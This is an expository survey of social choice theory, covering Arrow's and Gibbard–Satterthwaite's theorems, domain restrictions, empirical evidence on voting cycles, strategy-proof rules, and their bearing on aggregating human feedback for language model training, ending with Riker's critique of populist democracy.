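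Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when a rule can use the strength of each voter's preferences but can't compare strengths between voters. With only two options, a change of scale can turn any gap between a voter's utilities into any other. If Voter 1's utilities for A and B are 6 and 5, multiplying them by 100 and subtracting 500 makes them 100 and 0. A is still higher, but nothing else is preserved. A third option, C, would help, because the voter's gap between A and B could be measured against the gap between B and C, but Independence rules out using C to rank A and B. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's proof applies again.

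What a rule can do therefore depends on which comparisons between people make sense.

| What the numbers can show | Changes that make no real difference | Rules that meet Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Any change that keeps each person's order | Only dictatorships |
| How each person's own gains compare | Rescaling or shifting each person's numbers separately | Only dictatorships |
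| How gains compare between people | Rescaling everyone's numbers equally, or shifting each person's separately | Adding up utilities, among others |
| Who is better off than whom | Any order-preserving change applied to everyone alike | Ranking by the worst-off person, among others |

Samuelson had conjectured that an impossibility would also hold if both the individuals and the group expressed their preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent a person's choices between gambles and have no fixed unit or zero. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous rules, where small changes in individual preferences never make the group's preferences jump, but the conjecture is false if the rule doesn't have to be continuous.

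Putting everyone on the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, still compares people, because it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. It also breaks Independence. With the voters above, B wins with about 1.67 points, against 1.6 for C and 1.11 for A. Now suppose voter 3's original utility for C falls from 14 to 6.25, so that C is still voter 3's favorite. Voter 3's score for A rises from 0.11 to 0.8, and A overtakes B with 1.8 points, only because voter 3 likes C less than before.

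So interpersonal comparisons of utility can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but people who use them must answer his view that they are meaningless. They must also choose between maximizing total utility and helping the worst-off, which lead to different options in the example.

Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that allowing these comparisons isn't the only reasonable way out of Arrow's theorem, though economists often treat it as the natural one. Independence stops a rule from comparing people's utilities and from considering third options when it ranks a pair. Adding up utilities lifts the first restriction and keeps the second, while the Borda count and the fruit rule do the reverse. Fleurbaey and Mongin see no obvious reason to blame one restriction more than the other for Arrow's result.

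### Grades

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that voters should grade the options. Grades such as "good" or "poor" are ordered, but they don't measure the gaps between them. They still carry more information than a ranking, which can't distinguish "good" against "acceptable" from "good" against "terrible". With an odd number of voters, the simplest rule ranks options by their median grade. Here the voters again have Condorcet's preferences.

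| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Terrible | Poor | Poor |
| B | Good | Good | Terrible | Good |
| C | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

Median grading ranks B first, then C, then A. It meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. It satisfies Independence because the ranking of A and B depends only on the grades people give those two. However, it can overrule a majority. Here it puts B above A even though voters 1 and 3 both prefer A.

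Arrow came to see the appeal of this idea. In the Center for Election Science's 2012 *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he described voters sorting candidates into three or four classes, such as "good" and "very bad", and said that his theorem didn't cover this. The encyclopedia quotes him as saying that grading "changes the nature of voting".

Balinski and Laraki say voters need a common language of grades, but they don't define this precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 why it matters. Suppose voter 1 is a harsh grader and expresses the same preferences by calling A "acceptable", B "poor" and C "terrible". The medians for A and B are now both "poor", while C's is still "acceptable", so C wins instead of B. If people's thresholds can differ this much, nobody can tell from the grades whether voter 1 dislikes the options or just has high standards. Morreau proved that the grades then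 contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again.

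## When do people's actual preferences avoid cycles?

A group that has only its members' rankings can still avoid Arrow's impossibility result if the profiles that cause it never arise. The assumption that only some profiles can arise is called a domain restriction, and some domain restrictions guarantee that majority voting never produces a cycle. There is now a lot of data on whether real preferences satisfy these restrictions.

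### Three bears and a median

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the best-known restriction with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa bear likes it as hot as possible, so he ranks the options hot, warm, cold. Mama bear ranks them cold, warm, hot. Baby bear likes warm porridge best and puts hot second, because hot porridge will cool down. If the options are placed on a line from cold to hot, each bear has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences with this shape are called single-peaked.

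A profile is single-peaked only if the options can be arranged on one line so that every voter likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that voter's favorite. The bears disagree about how hot the porridge should be, but they all judge it by temperature. Condorcet's profile (ABC, BCA, CAB) fits no line, because whichever option goes in the middle, one voter ranks it last.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their profile is single-peaked, pairwise majority voting always gives a ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Here the median voter is Baby bear, and warm porridge beats both hot and cold by two votes to one. Any option colder than the median voter's favourite loses to it, because the median voter and everyone who likes their porridge hotter form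 a majority. Any hotter option loses by the same argument.

The options further down can't form a cycle either. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and B is between A and C on the line. Any two majorities have at least one voter in common, so somebody prefers C to A and A to B. That person ranks B last, but nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one of three options last.

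If an odd number of voters always have single-peaked preferences, majority voting satisfies social ordering, the only one of Arrow's conditions that it otherwise breaks. It still satisfies non-dictatorship, as long as the median voter isn't the same person in every profile. The only condition it gives up is unrestricted domain.

This restriction excludes a larger share of the possible rankings as the number of options grows. With three options, four of the six possible rankings fit a given line. With four options, 8 of 24 fit, and with seven, only 64 of 5,040 do.

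### Weaker restrictions, and ties

In 1966 Sen found a more general condition, called value restriction. It requires that among any three options there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet it because nobody ranks the option in the middle of the line last. But the condition can hold even when people don't agree on a line. For example, if everyone either loves or hates one of three candidates, so that nobody ranks her second, the three can't form a cycle. This is again because majorities overlap, so a cycle requires each option to come first for somebody, second for somebody and last for somebody.

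Of the 216 profiles for three voters and three options, 168 are single-peaked on some line, and all but the 12 that produce a cycle are value-restricted. With more voters, a profile can avoid cycles without being value-restricted, even when every possible ranking occurs. Mathematicians are still working out which sets of rankings always lead to a majority winner, and *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) investigates these sets for up to seven options.

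Black's result needs an odd number of voters. Suppose one voter ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B–C–A. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, yet both prefer C to A, so the results don't form a ranking. One remedy is to add an imaginary voter whose ranking fits the line and never changes. If this voter's ranking is BCA, the group's ranking is BCA too. Hervé Moulin introduced these "phantom" voters in 1980 to describe rules that voters can't manipulate.

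### More than one dimension

Many decisions involve more than one dimension. Suppose a committee of three has to set spending on parks and libraries, in millions. Member 1 wants to spend 4 on each, member 2 wants 12 on parks and 4 on libraries, and member 3 wants 4 on parks and 12 on libraries. Each member prefers the plan closest to their ideal in straight-line distance. The table shows what can happen if the committee starts with 6 on each and votes on one new plan at a time.

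| Plan (parks, libraries) | Distance for member 1 | Distance for member 2 | Distance for member 3 | Who votes for it over the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 | |
| 9, 9 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2 and 3 |
| 9, 0 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 13.0 | 1 and 2 |
| 0, 0 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 1 and 3 |

After three majority votes, the committee spends nothing on either, which is twice as far from every member's ideal as the plan it started with. All three members would then vote to go back to 6 and 6, which completes the cycle.

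In 1967 Plott showed that a plan beats all others only in the special case where the voters' ideal points balance around it, with each voter on one side matched by another in exactly the opposite direction. If member 1 wanted 8 on both parks and libraries, halfway between the other two members, that plan would win every vote. Changing member 1's figure for libraries to 7 would leave no plan that beats all others. Richard McKelvey proved in 1979 that without this symmetry a cycle can extend over the whole range of options. Whoever chooses the order of the votes could then, in principle, lead the group to almost any plan.

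McKelvey's result is alarming for a committee whose members can propose any plan, but less so for a large electorate choosing among a few fixed candidates. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) describes a model in which voters' ideal points follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in any number of dimensions. In this model, the chance of a cycle among given candidates approaches zero as the electorate grows, because the candidate closer to the centre wins each pairwise vote.

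### How often cycles occur

Theorists have often estimated the frequency of cycles by assuming that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three voters and three options, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. It rises towards 8.77% as the number of voters grows.

The limit comes from treating the three majority margins (A over B, B over C and C over A) as random. When rankings are random, a voter who prefers A to B will probably prefer C to B, and the correlation between the first two margins is −1/3. The other pairs of margins have the same correlation. In a large electorate the margins follow a joint normal distribution, and the chance that all three are positive is 1/8 − (3/4π) arcsin(1/3), or 4.39%. The cycle in the other direction is just as likely, so the total chance of a cycle is 8.77%. Song also reports a model that treats every possible split of the electorate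 among the six rankings as equally likely, which gives 6.25%.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under random rankings, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into separate small groups, each of which has its own chance of a cycle. With a large electorate and 30 options split into ten groups of three, the chance that at least one of the ten groups contains a cycle is about 60%. With 99 options split into 33 groups, it is about 95%.

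Real voters produce far fewer cycles than random rankings would. The cleanest evidence comes from ranked-ballot elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked 1,936 of these for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other one in pairwise votes. Even at the three-candidate rate of 8.77% for random rankings, about 170 elections should have lacked one, but only 16 did.

Most elections don't collect rankings, so other researchers use surveys. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, studied 424,413 people in 59 countries who had rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale after national elections. They converted the ratings into rankings and tested each election by drawing 10,000 new samples from its respondents. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election had a cycle at the top, and it disappeared when they reweighted the respondents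 to correct for under-represented groups. Song took ratings of politicians from 1,022 German surveys and checked every set of three politicians for cycles. Song also reports that Nicholas Mattei did the same with Netflix users' film ratings.

| Data | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked ballots, United States | 538 elections | 2 without a Condorcet winner (0.4%) |
| Ranked ballots, Scottish councils | 1,070 elections | 14 without a Condorcet winner (1.3%) |
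| Ranked ballots, Australia | 328 elections | None without a Condorcet winner |
| Small online polls | 22,309 polls | 26.4% without a Condorcet winner |
| Post-election surveys, 59 countries | 8,099 sets of three, from 253 elections | 5 cycles (0.06%) |
| German surveys, 1977–2019 | 181,579 sets of three | 206 cycles (0.11%) |
| Netflix ratings | Three samples of 2,000 films each | 0.04–0.06% of sets of three |

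The online polls stand out, but Todd and Volić don't separate cycles from ties, and ties are much more common in small groups. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options.

Cycles sometimes happen in real elections. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, Todd and Volić found that Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Worlobah won the seat under instant runoff. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) describes a probable cycle that Warren Smith inferred from opinion polls for Romania's 2009 presidential election. A majority seems to have preferred the third-placed candidate, Crin Antonescu, to the winner, Traian Băsescu.

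Kurrild-Klitgaard asks whether such cases are rare or just rarely seen. Riker thought cycles were almost everywhere but went unnoticed because nobody had recorded the rankings. He supported this view with historical cases that Mackie later disputed. As late as 2014, Van Deemen's review *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* described opinions ranging from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". The newer data make Riker's view hard to defend for elections with large electorates. But Barbaro and Kurella treated each country as a single district, so they would have missed cycles among local candidates.

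Cycles are rare even though large electorates almost never satisfy Black's or Sen's condition. With so many voters, somebody holds almost every possible ranking, so value restriction nearly always fails. But a few voters who violate the condition are rarely enough to create a cycle. If A beats B by ten votes and C beats A by ten votes, at least ten people must rank the options CAB. A cycle therefore requires either very close results or many people who rank the middle option last.

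A cycle is often unlikely even when the head-to-head results are close. In a survey about the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only strict ranking that counts towards both reversals. Barbaro and Kurella calculate that a fresh sample would almost never contain enough extra people with that ranking to reverse both results.

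Their data also suggest that cycles can be rare even when voters' preferences don't fall along a single dimension. A statistical analysis of the ratings found two or three underlying dimensions in 83% of the elections, yet there were almost no cycles.

So a theorem that requires a rule to handle every profile may matter little for the profiles a group actually produces. A town that elects its mayor by pairwise majority might go a century without a cycle. But this depends on what people are choosing between. Suppose three selfish people vote on how to divide nine coins, and the proposals are 5–4–0, 0–5–4 and 4–0–5. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one. Low rates of cycles in party elections are not evidence that cycles are rare in votes like this, or when annotators compare a chatbot's responses. Anyone who relies on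 a domain restriction has to show that it holds, at least roughly, for the choice at hand.

### Can discussion create the structure?

Several political theorists have suggested that a group can bring its preferences closer to single-peakedness by talking. People who discuss energy policy, for instance, may come to see it as a trade-off between cost and pollution, with coal at one end and wind power at the other, even if they still disagree about what to choose.

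*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls. In each, a random sample of people answer questions, receive balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend in small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then answer the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, with 132 to 343 participants each. For each issue, the researchers found the line on which the most people's rankings were single-peaked and measured the share of people this included.

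The biggest change, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was in New Haven, Connecticut, where 132 people ranked four ways for neighbouring towns to share property-tax revenue. The average rise across all thirteen issues was 10 percentage points, but the size of the rise depended on how much public attention an issue had already had.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
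|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 points | +20.9 points | +13.3 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 points | +13.0 points | +10.3 points |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 points | +8.1 points | −10.6 points |

The last two columns divide participants by how many factual questions they got right at the end, and leave out three low-attention issues that lacked suitable questions. The gap between the two columns fits the idea that learning brings structure. But nobody assigned people to be well informed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

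More participants' rankings came to fit a common line, even though agreement about the best option fell slightly on average. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions themselves mattered. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the local airport first. In each half, most or all of the increase in rankings that fit a common line on revenue sharing came around the time they discussed it.

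The study gives only indirect evidence about cycles, because all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions. List and colleagues rely instead on simulations of a million random profiles, in which profiles closer to single-peakedness had a Condorcet winner more often.

Deliberation had the opposite effect in some other simulations. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, modelled people who revise their rankings as they learn what others think. When the simulated participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create irrational group preferences instead of removing them, whether or not the participants came to see the issue in the same terms. Rafiee Rad and Roy also argue that single-peakedness is the wrong goal if people may be indifferent between options. Coherent majorities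 then require "single-plateaued" preferences, in which several neighbouring options can tie as a person's favourite. Deliberation did tend to bring the simulated participants closer to single-plateaued preferences, but the usual explanation, that people come to agree on what the issue is about, doesn't apply to these preferences.

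## Can an aggregation rule be made proof against strategic voting?

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but voters can misreport their rankings to get a result they prefer. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, that hardly any rule is strategy-proof.

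The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, a strategy-proof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite among those options always wins. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting against your favourite can never help it win.

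The Borda count is vulnerable to strategic voting when there are more than two options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, voter 1 makes A win by moving B from second place to last.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD, BACD, BACD (all honest) | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | B |
| ACDB, BACD, BACD (voter 1 moves B to last) | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | A |
| ACDB, BCDA, BCDA (the others move A to last) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | B and C tie |

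The encyclopedia points out that voter 1's move works only if the other two don't anticipate it. If they misreport their rankings too, C ties for first place, although all three voters think C is worse than both A and B. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses "manipulation" only as a technical term for such misreporting, and voter 1 may have done nothing shameful. But a group that uses the Borda count can't be sure that the winner reflects what its members think.

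Grading avoids Arrow's theorem but doesn't prevent strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that under any nontrivial procedure, whatever people are allowed to submit, someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. In the earlier median grading example, B won with a median of "good". Voter 3, who prefers C to A and A to B, had graded A "poor". If voter 3 grades A "excellent" instead, A's median rises to "excellent" and A wins, which voter 3 prefers to B winning.

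### The link to Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about collective rankings and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about single winners, but the second follows from the first. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a short derivation for rankings without ties.

Suppose a rule is strategy-proof, and one voter's new ballot changes the winner from A to B. Then the voter must have ranked A above B on the old ballot and B above A on the new one. If the old ballot had B above A, a voter who really held that ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot. The same argument with the ballots swapped shows that the new ballot must have B above A.

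We can use such a rule to build a collective ranking. To compare A and B, we move both to the top of everyone's ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and see which one wins. One of them has to win. Suppose we start from ballots on which A wins and switch the voters to their new ballots one at a time. The winner can never become a third option, because every new ballot ranks that option below both A and B.

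The resulting ranking satisfies Independence. If two profiles agree on A against B, we can turn one into the other voter by voter, with A and B always at the top. No voter changes their order of A and B, so the winner can't change. The ranking also has no cycles. If we move A, B and C to the top together, one of them wins, say A. Moving B or C back down can't make A lose to the other, so A beats both. The ranking also satisfies weak Pareto. By Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator, who is also a dictator under the original rule.

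In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) used a computer to check a proof that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows from Arrow's theorem. In *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò derived both theorems from a single principle.

According to the encyclopedia, the political scientist Iain McLean used this connection to defend Independence, writing that without it "you have gross manipulability". But keeping Independence doesn't make a rule strategy-proof. Suppose a committee with Condorcet's preferences (ABC, BCA, CAB) votes on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. But if voter 1, who likes C least, votes for B in the first round, B wins that round and then beats C. Voter 1 gains by lying even though each vote depends only on how people rank the two options in it.

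### Medians

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking. If their preferences are single-peaked, a rule can be strategy-proof without a dictator. Suppose the three bears' ideal porridge temperatures are 40, 60 and 80 degrees. If the rule picks the average, 60, Papa bear, who wants 80, can raise it to about 67 by claiming to want 100. If the rule picks the median, also 60, the same claim changes nothing. He could move the median only by naming a temperature below 60, which would make the porridge colder.

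Moulin extended the median rule to a family of strategy-proof rules by adding phantom votes, which are fixed in advance. If we add two phantom votes at 0 degrees, the median of the five votes is the lowest real vote, 40. Two at 100 degrees give the highest real vote, 80, and one at each end gives the ordinary median. A group can therefore choose how far to favour lower or higher temperatures without giving anyone a reason to lie.

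This requires all the options to fit on one line. With several dimensions, a group can take the median on each one separately, but everybody may prefer some other option to the result. Suppose three committee members each want to spend 3 million on a different project and nothing on the other two. The median for every project is zero, so the committee spends nothing. If each member prefers the plan closest to their ideal in straight-line distance, all three would rather spend 1 million on each project.

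Voting on each issue separately also requires separable preferences, meaning that whether someone wants one thing can't depend on what else they get. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, questions whether annotators' preferences about a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness are separable, because a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk.

### Lotteries

A group could also let chance play a part. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two simple examples of strategy-proof lotteries. In the first, now known as random dictatorship, the group draws one ballot at random and adopts that voter's favourite. In the second, the group draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Under either method, casting a false ballot can hurt a voter but cannot help.

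Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, but he proved that if people rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof lottery is a random mixture of two kinds of scheme: those in which only one voter has any influence, and those in which only two options can win. When only two options can win, everyone may prefer a third to the winner. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never choose one when everyone prefers another, the only strategy-proof lotteries left are random dictatorships.

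A random dictatorship treats voters equally if each ballot is equally likely to be drawn, but it leaves no room for compromise. Suppose voter 1 values A at 10, C at 9 and B at 0, while voter 2 values B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. Drawing a ballot at random gives each voter an expected value of 5. C would give them both 9, but it never wins because it is nobody's favourite. Gibbard also proved that a strategy-proof scheme must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. He thought strategy-proofness came only at an "exhorbitant price".

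### Payments

A group can use payments to make exaggeration expensive. In Nisan's simplest example, an auction invented by the economist William Vickrey, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding what the item is worth to them is always the best strategy. If the winner paid nothing, everyone would exaggerate, and if the winner paid their own bid, people would bid less than the item is worth to them.

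The same idea works for group decisions. The group picks the option with the highest total reported value, and each person pays the amount by which their participation reduces the others' total value. Suppose Ann would pay $50 to have A rather than B, while Bob and Carol would each pay $20 to have B. A wins, $50 to $40, and Ann pays the $40 that Bob and Carol lose. If A were worth only $30 to her, she could still get it by claiming $50, but she would lose $10 overall.

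This requires more than rankings. It assumes that people can put a price on every option, and that a dollar adds the same amount to anyone's utility. Adding up the prices compares utility between people, and it gives a rich person who cares a little as much say as a poor person who cares a lot.

### Large electorates

Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how often a rule fails. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. Suppose ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet. With three voters and three options, there are 216 profiles in which no voter ranks two options equally. Somebody can gain by lying in 36 of them, and in all 36 each voter has a different favourite.

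In a large electorate, one ballot rarely changes the outcome. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, note that under plurality voting, the share of profiles on which any single voter can gain by voting strategically shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so an electorate a hundred times larger would cut it roughly tenfold.

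But this only applies to voters who act alone. In the earlier example of vote-splitting, C had 45 votes, B had 40 and A had 15, and A's supporters all preferred B to C. None of them could change the result alone, but if six of them voted for B, B would win by 46 to 45. Supporters of a candidate with no chance have good reason to do this, and they need little coordination when they have all seen the same polls.

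### Is it too hard to work out how to cheat?

In 1989, as Friedgut and colleagues recount, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule might still be safe in practice if voters can't work out how to manipulate it. They constructed a rule for which finding a lie that helps the voter is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of candidates grows. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, a method used in real elections.

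These results concern the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if most examples of it are easy, and a rule offers little protection if only a few unusual elections are hard to manipulate. If there are only a few candidates, a voter who knows the other ballots can also try every possible ballot (six, with three candidates).

Friedgut and colleagues studied how often a voter gains by switching to a random ballot when the profile is also random. For three options, they proved that the probabilities of a profitable switch, added up over all n voters, are at least Cε⁶, where ε measures how far the rule is from being a dictatorship or having only two possible winners, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on n. So under any rule well away from those two kinds of rule, at least one voter can gain by guessing a ballot at random, with a probability that shrinks no faster than 1/n.

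Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this to four or more options, for rules that treat all options alike. They concluded that computational difficulty "cannot hide manipulations completely". *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) dropped the requirement that rules treat all options alike.

However, the guaranteed rates are tiny. Isaksson and colleagues prove that with q options and n voters, someone can gain on at least a fraction 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³q⁻³⁰ of profiles. For 100 voters and four options, that is less than one profile in 10²⁸. Real rules may be far easier to manipulate, but the theorem doesn't show it. The theorem matters for theory because a computational barrier to manipulation would require the fraction to shrink exponentially as elections grow, and the theorem rules that out.

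Friedgut and colleagues also explain why computational difficulty may still offer some protection. Real votes aren't uniformly random, and the opportunities to manipulate might belong to a small minority of voters while most can't find any. So computational difficulty can make manipulation less common, but nobody has shown that it makes a reasonable rule safe in typical elections.

### Strategic annotators

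People who provide feedback for RLHF may also have reasons to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when annotators' judgments depend on factors missing from the reward model's input, training implicitly follows the Borda count. Annotators can then influence the model as voter 1 influenced the election. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that crowd workers may misreport to increase their pay as well as their influence. Most of this research shows what annotators could gain by misreporting but doesn't measure how many do it.

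Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who each want the trained model to suit their own preferences. Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and a strategic labeler answers as if the weights were different. The researchers show that two existing training methods designed for diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their worst case, one labeler disagrees with all the others and pretends to care strongly about a feature that no labeler cares about.

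Requiring strategy-proofness can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn training problems into elections and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. For instance, a method might always follow one of ten labelers, even if that labeler's favourite response is worthless to the other nine and a compromise would suit all ten almost perfectly.

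Their own method leaves labelers a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeler's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimate of those medians. A labeler's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The limit on how far the model falls short of the best possible average welfare has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labelers. Adding labelers shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

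The method avoids the 1/k limit because it also assumes that developers can adjust each feature of the model's average behaviour independently of the others, as with the multidimensional median. This assumption fails if making a model more helpful also makes it less cautious.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses payments instead. In its setting, groups such as hospitals in one city share the cost of fine-tuning a model, and each reports a whole reward model. The provider maximises the groups' total reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every response but doesn't value them all equally can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. Charging each group for the loss it causes the others removes this incentive, and experimental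 results with language models were consistent with the theory. This could suit organisations that already pay for a service. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and it's hard to imagine charging annotators for their opinions.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, studies which rules are strategy-proof when people report their preferences directly, so that they don't have to be estimated, and utilities are linear in known features. Under these assumptions, a single list of numbers, the model's "impact", determines everyone's welfare. The paper proves that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each person faces a menu of possible impacts that their own report can't change, and the rule always delivers everyone's favourite from their menu. This characterisation is complete, but it doesn't specify which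 menus are compatible with each other, and an explicit description of all such rules remains an open problem.

The paper does identify one useful family of rules. Developers can treat each question the model will face as a choice between two responses and hold a separate vote on it. Majority voting on each question is then strategy-proof and has no dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because linear utilities exclude many of the preferences the theorem allows. Each voter's welfare adds up across the questions, so misreporting a preference on one can't bring a gain on another.

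Random dictatorship belongs to the same family, and the paper shows that a single model can at least approximately reproduce its average effects. In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Preferences didn't follow this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the losses were limited.

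*Algorithmic Impact* also finds that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as answering each question by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. This is strategy-proof if honest annotators always choose the response they prefer, but not if their honest choices are noisy. For example, someone who slightly prefers a response, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, can gain by choosing it every time.

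This is consistent with the finding that RLHF follows the manipulable Borda count, because the two results assume different uses of the scores. In *Algorithmic Impact*, the model chooses between two responses at a time, with probabilities that depend on the gap between their scores. An annotator who falsely ranks B below C and D only makes the model more likely to give C or D instead of B. If developers instead train the model to give the response with the highest score, the same lie can lower B's score enough for A to win.

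## Did Arrow's theorem show that only one kind of democracy makes sense?

William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) is the closest precedent for eliminative arguments about alignment. Riker, a political scientist, used the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite to rule out one theory of democracy and keep another. He called the theory he ruled out populism, which holds that what the people want as a body ought to be policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Populism in this sense has little to do with demagogues. Mackie, in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*, says it is what almost everyone means by democracy.

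The theory that survives, which Riker called liberalism, requires much less of elections. "The function of voting is to control officials, and no more," he wrote. An election only has to let voters remove people from office, not express anyone's will. The possibility of losing their jobs gives officials a reason not to be oppressive or inefficient.

### Riker's case against the popular will

Riker started from the fact that reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, as in the earlier example with 23 voters. The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle, as in Mackie's example with 100 voters.

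| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A wins under plurality voting. If the top two candidates go to a runoff, C beats A by 60 to 40, because B's supporters prefer C. The Borda count elects B, who would also beat either rival head to head. The choice of method also mattered when scientists ranked possible trajectories for a 1977 mission to Jupiter and Saturn. As Kurrild-Klitgaard recounts, two methods of combining their rankings picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and plurality voting would have picked a third.

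A populist therefore needs a reason to call one of these results the will of the people. Riker thought Arrow's theorem showed that there is no such reason, since every rule violates some reasonable standard of fairness. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, points out that this affects only a strong form of populism, which holds that preferences have a single correct representation. Under a weaker form, a group could agree in advance to use a particular rule, for example the Borda count, and treat whatever it produces as the group's will.

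Riker answered the weaker form by pointing to manipulation. People can vote strategically under almost any rule, and whoever controls the agenda may be able to steer the result. Michael Levine and Charles Plott used the agenda to steer their own flying club's vote on which plane to buy. A politician who is losing on the current issues can also raise a new one that splits the majority. So even when a group has agreed on a rule, its members can't be sure that the winner would have won if everyone had voted honestly on a neutral agenda.

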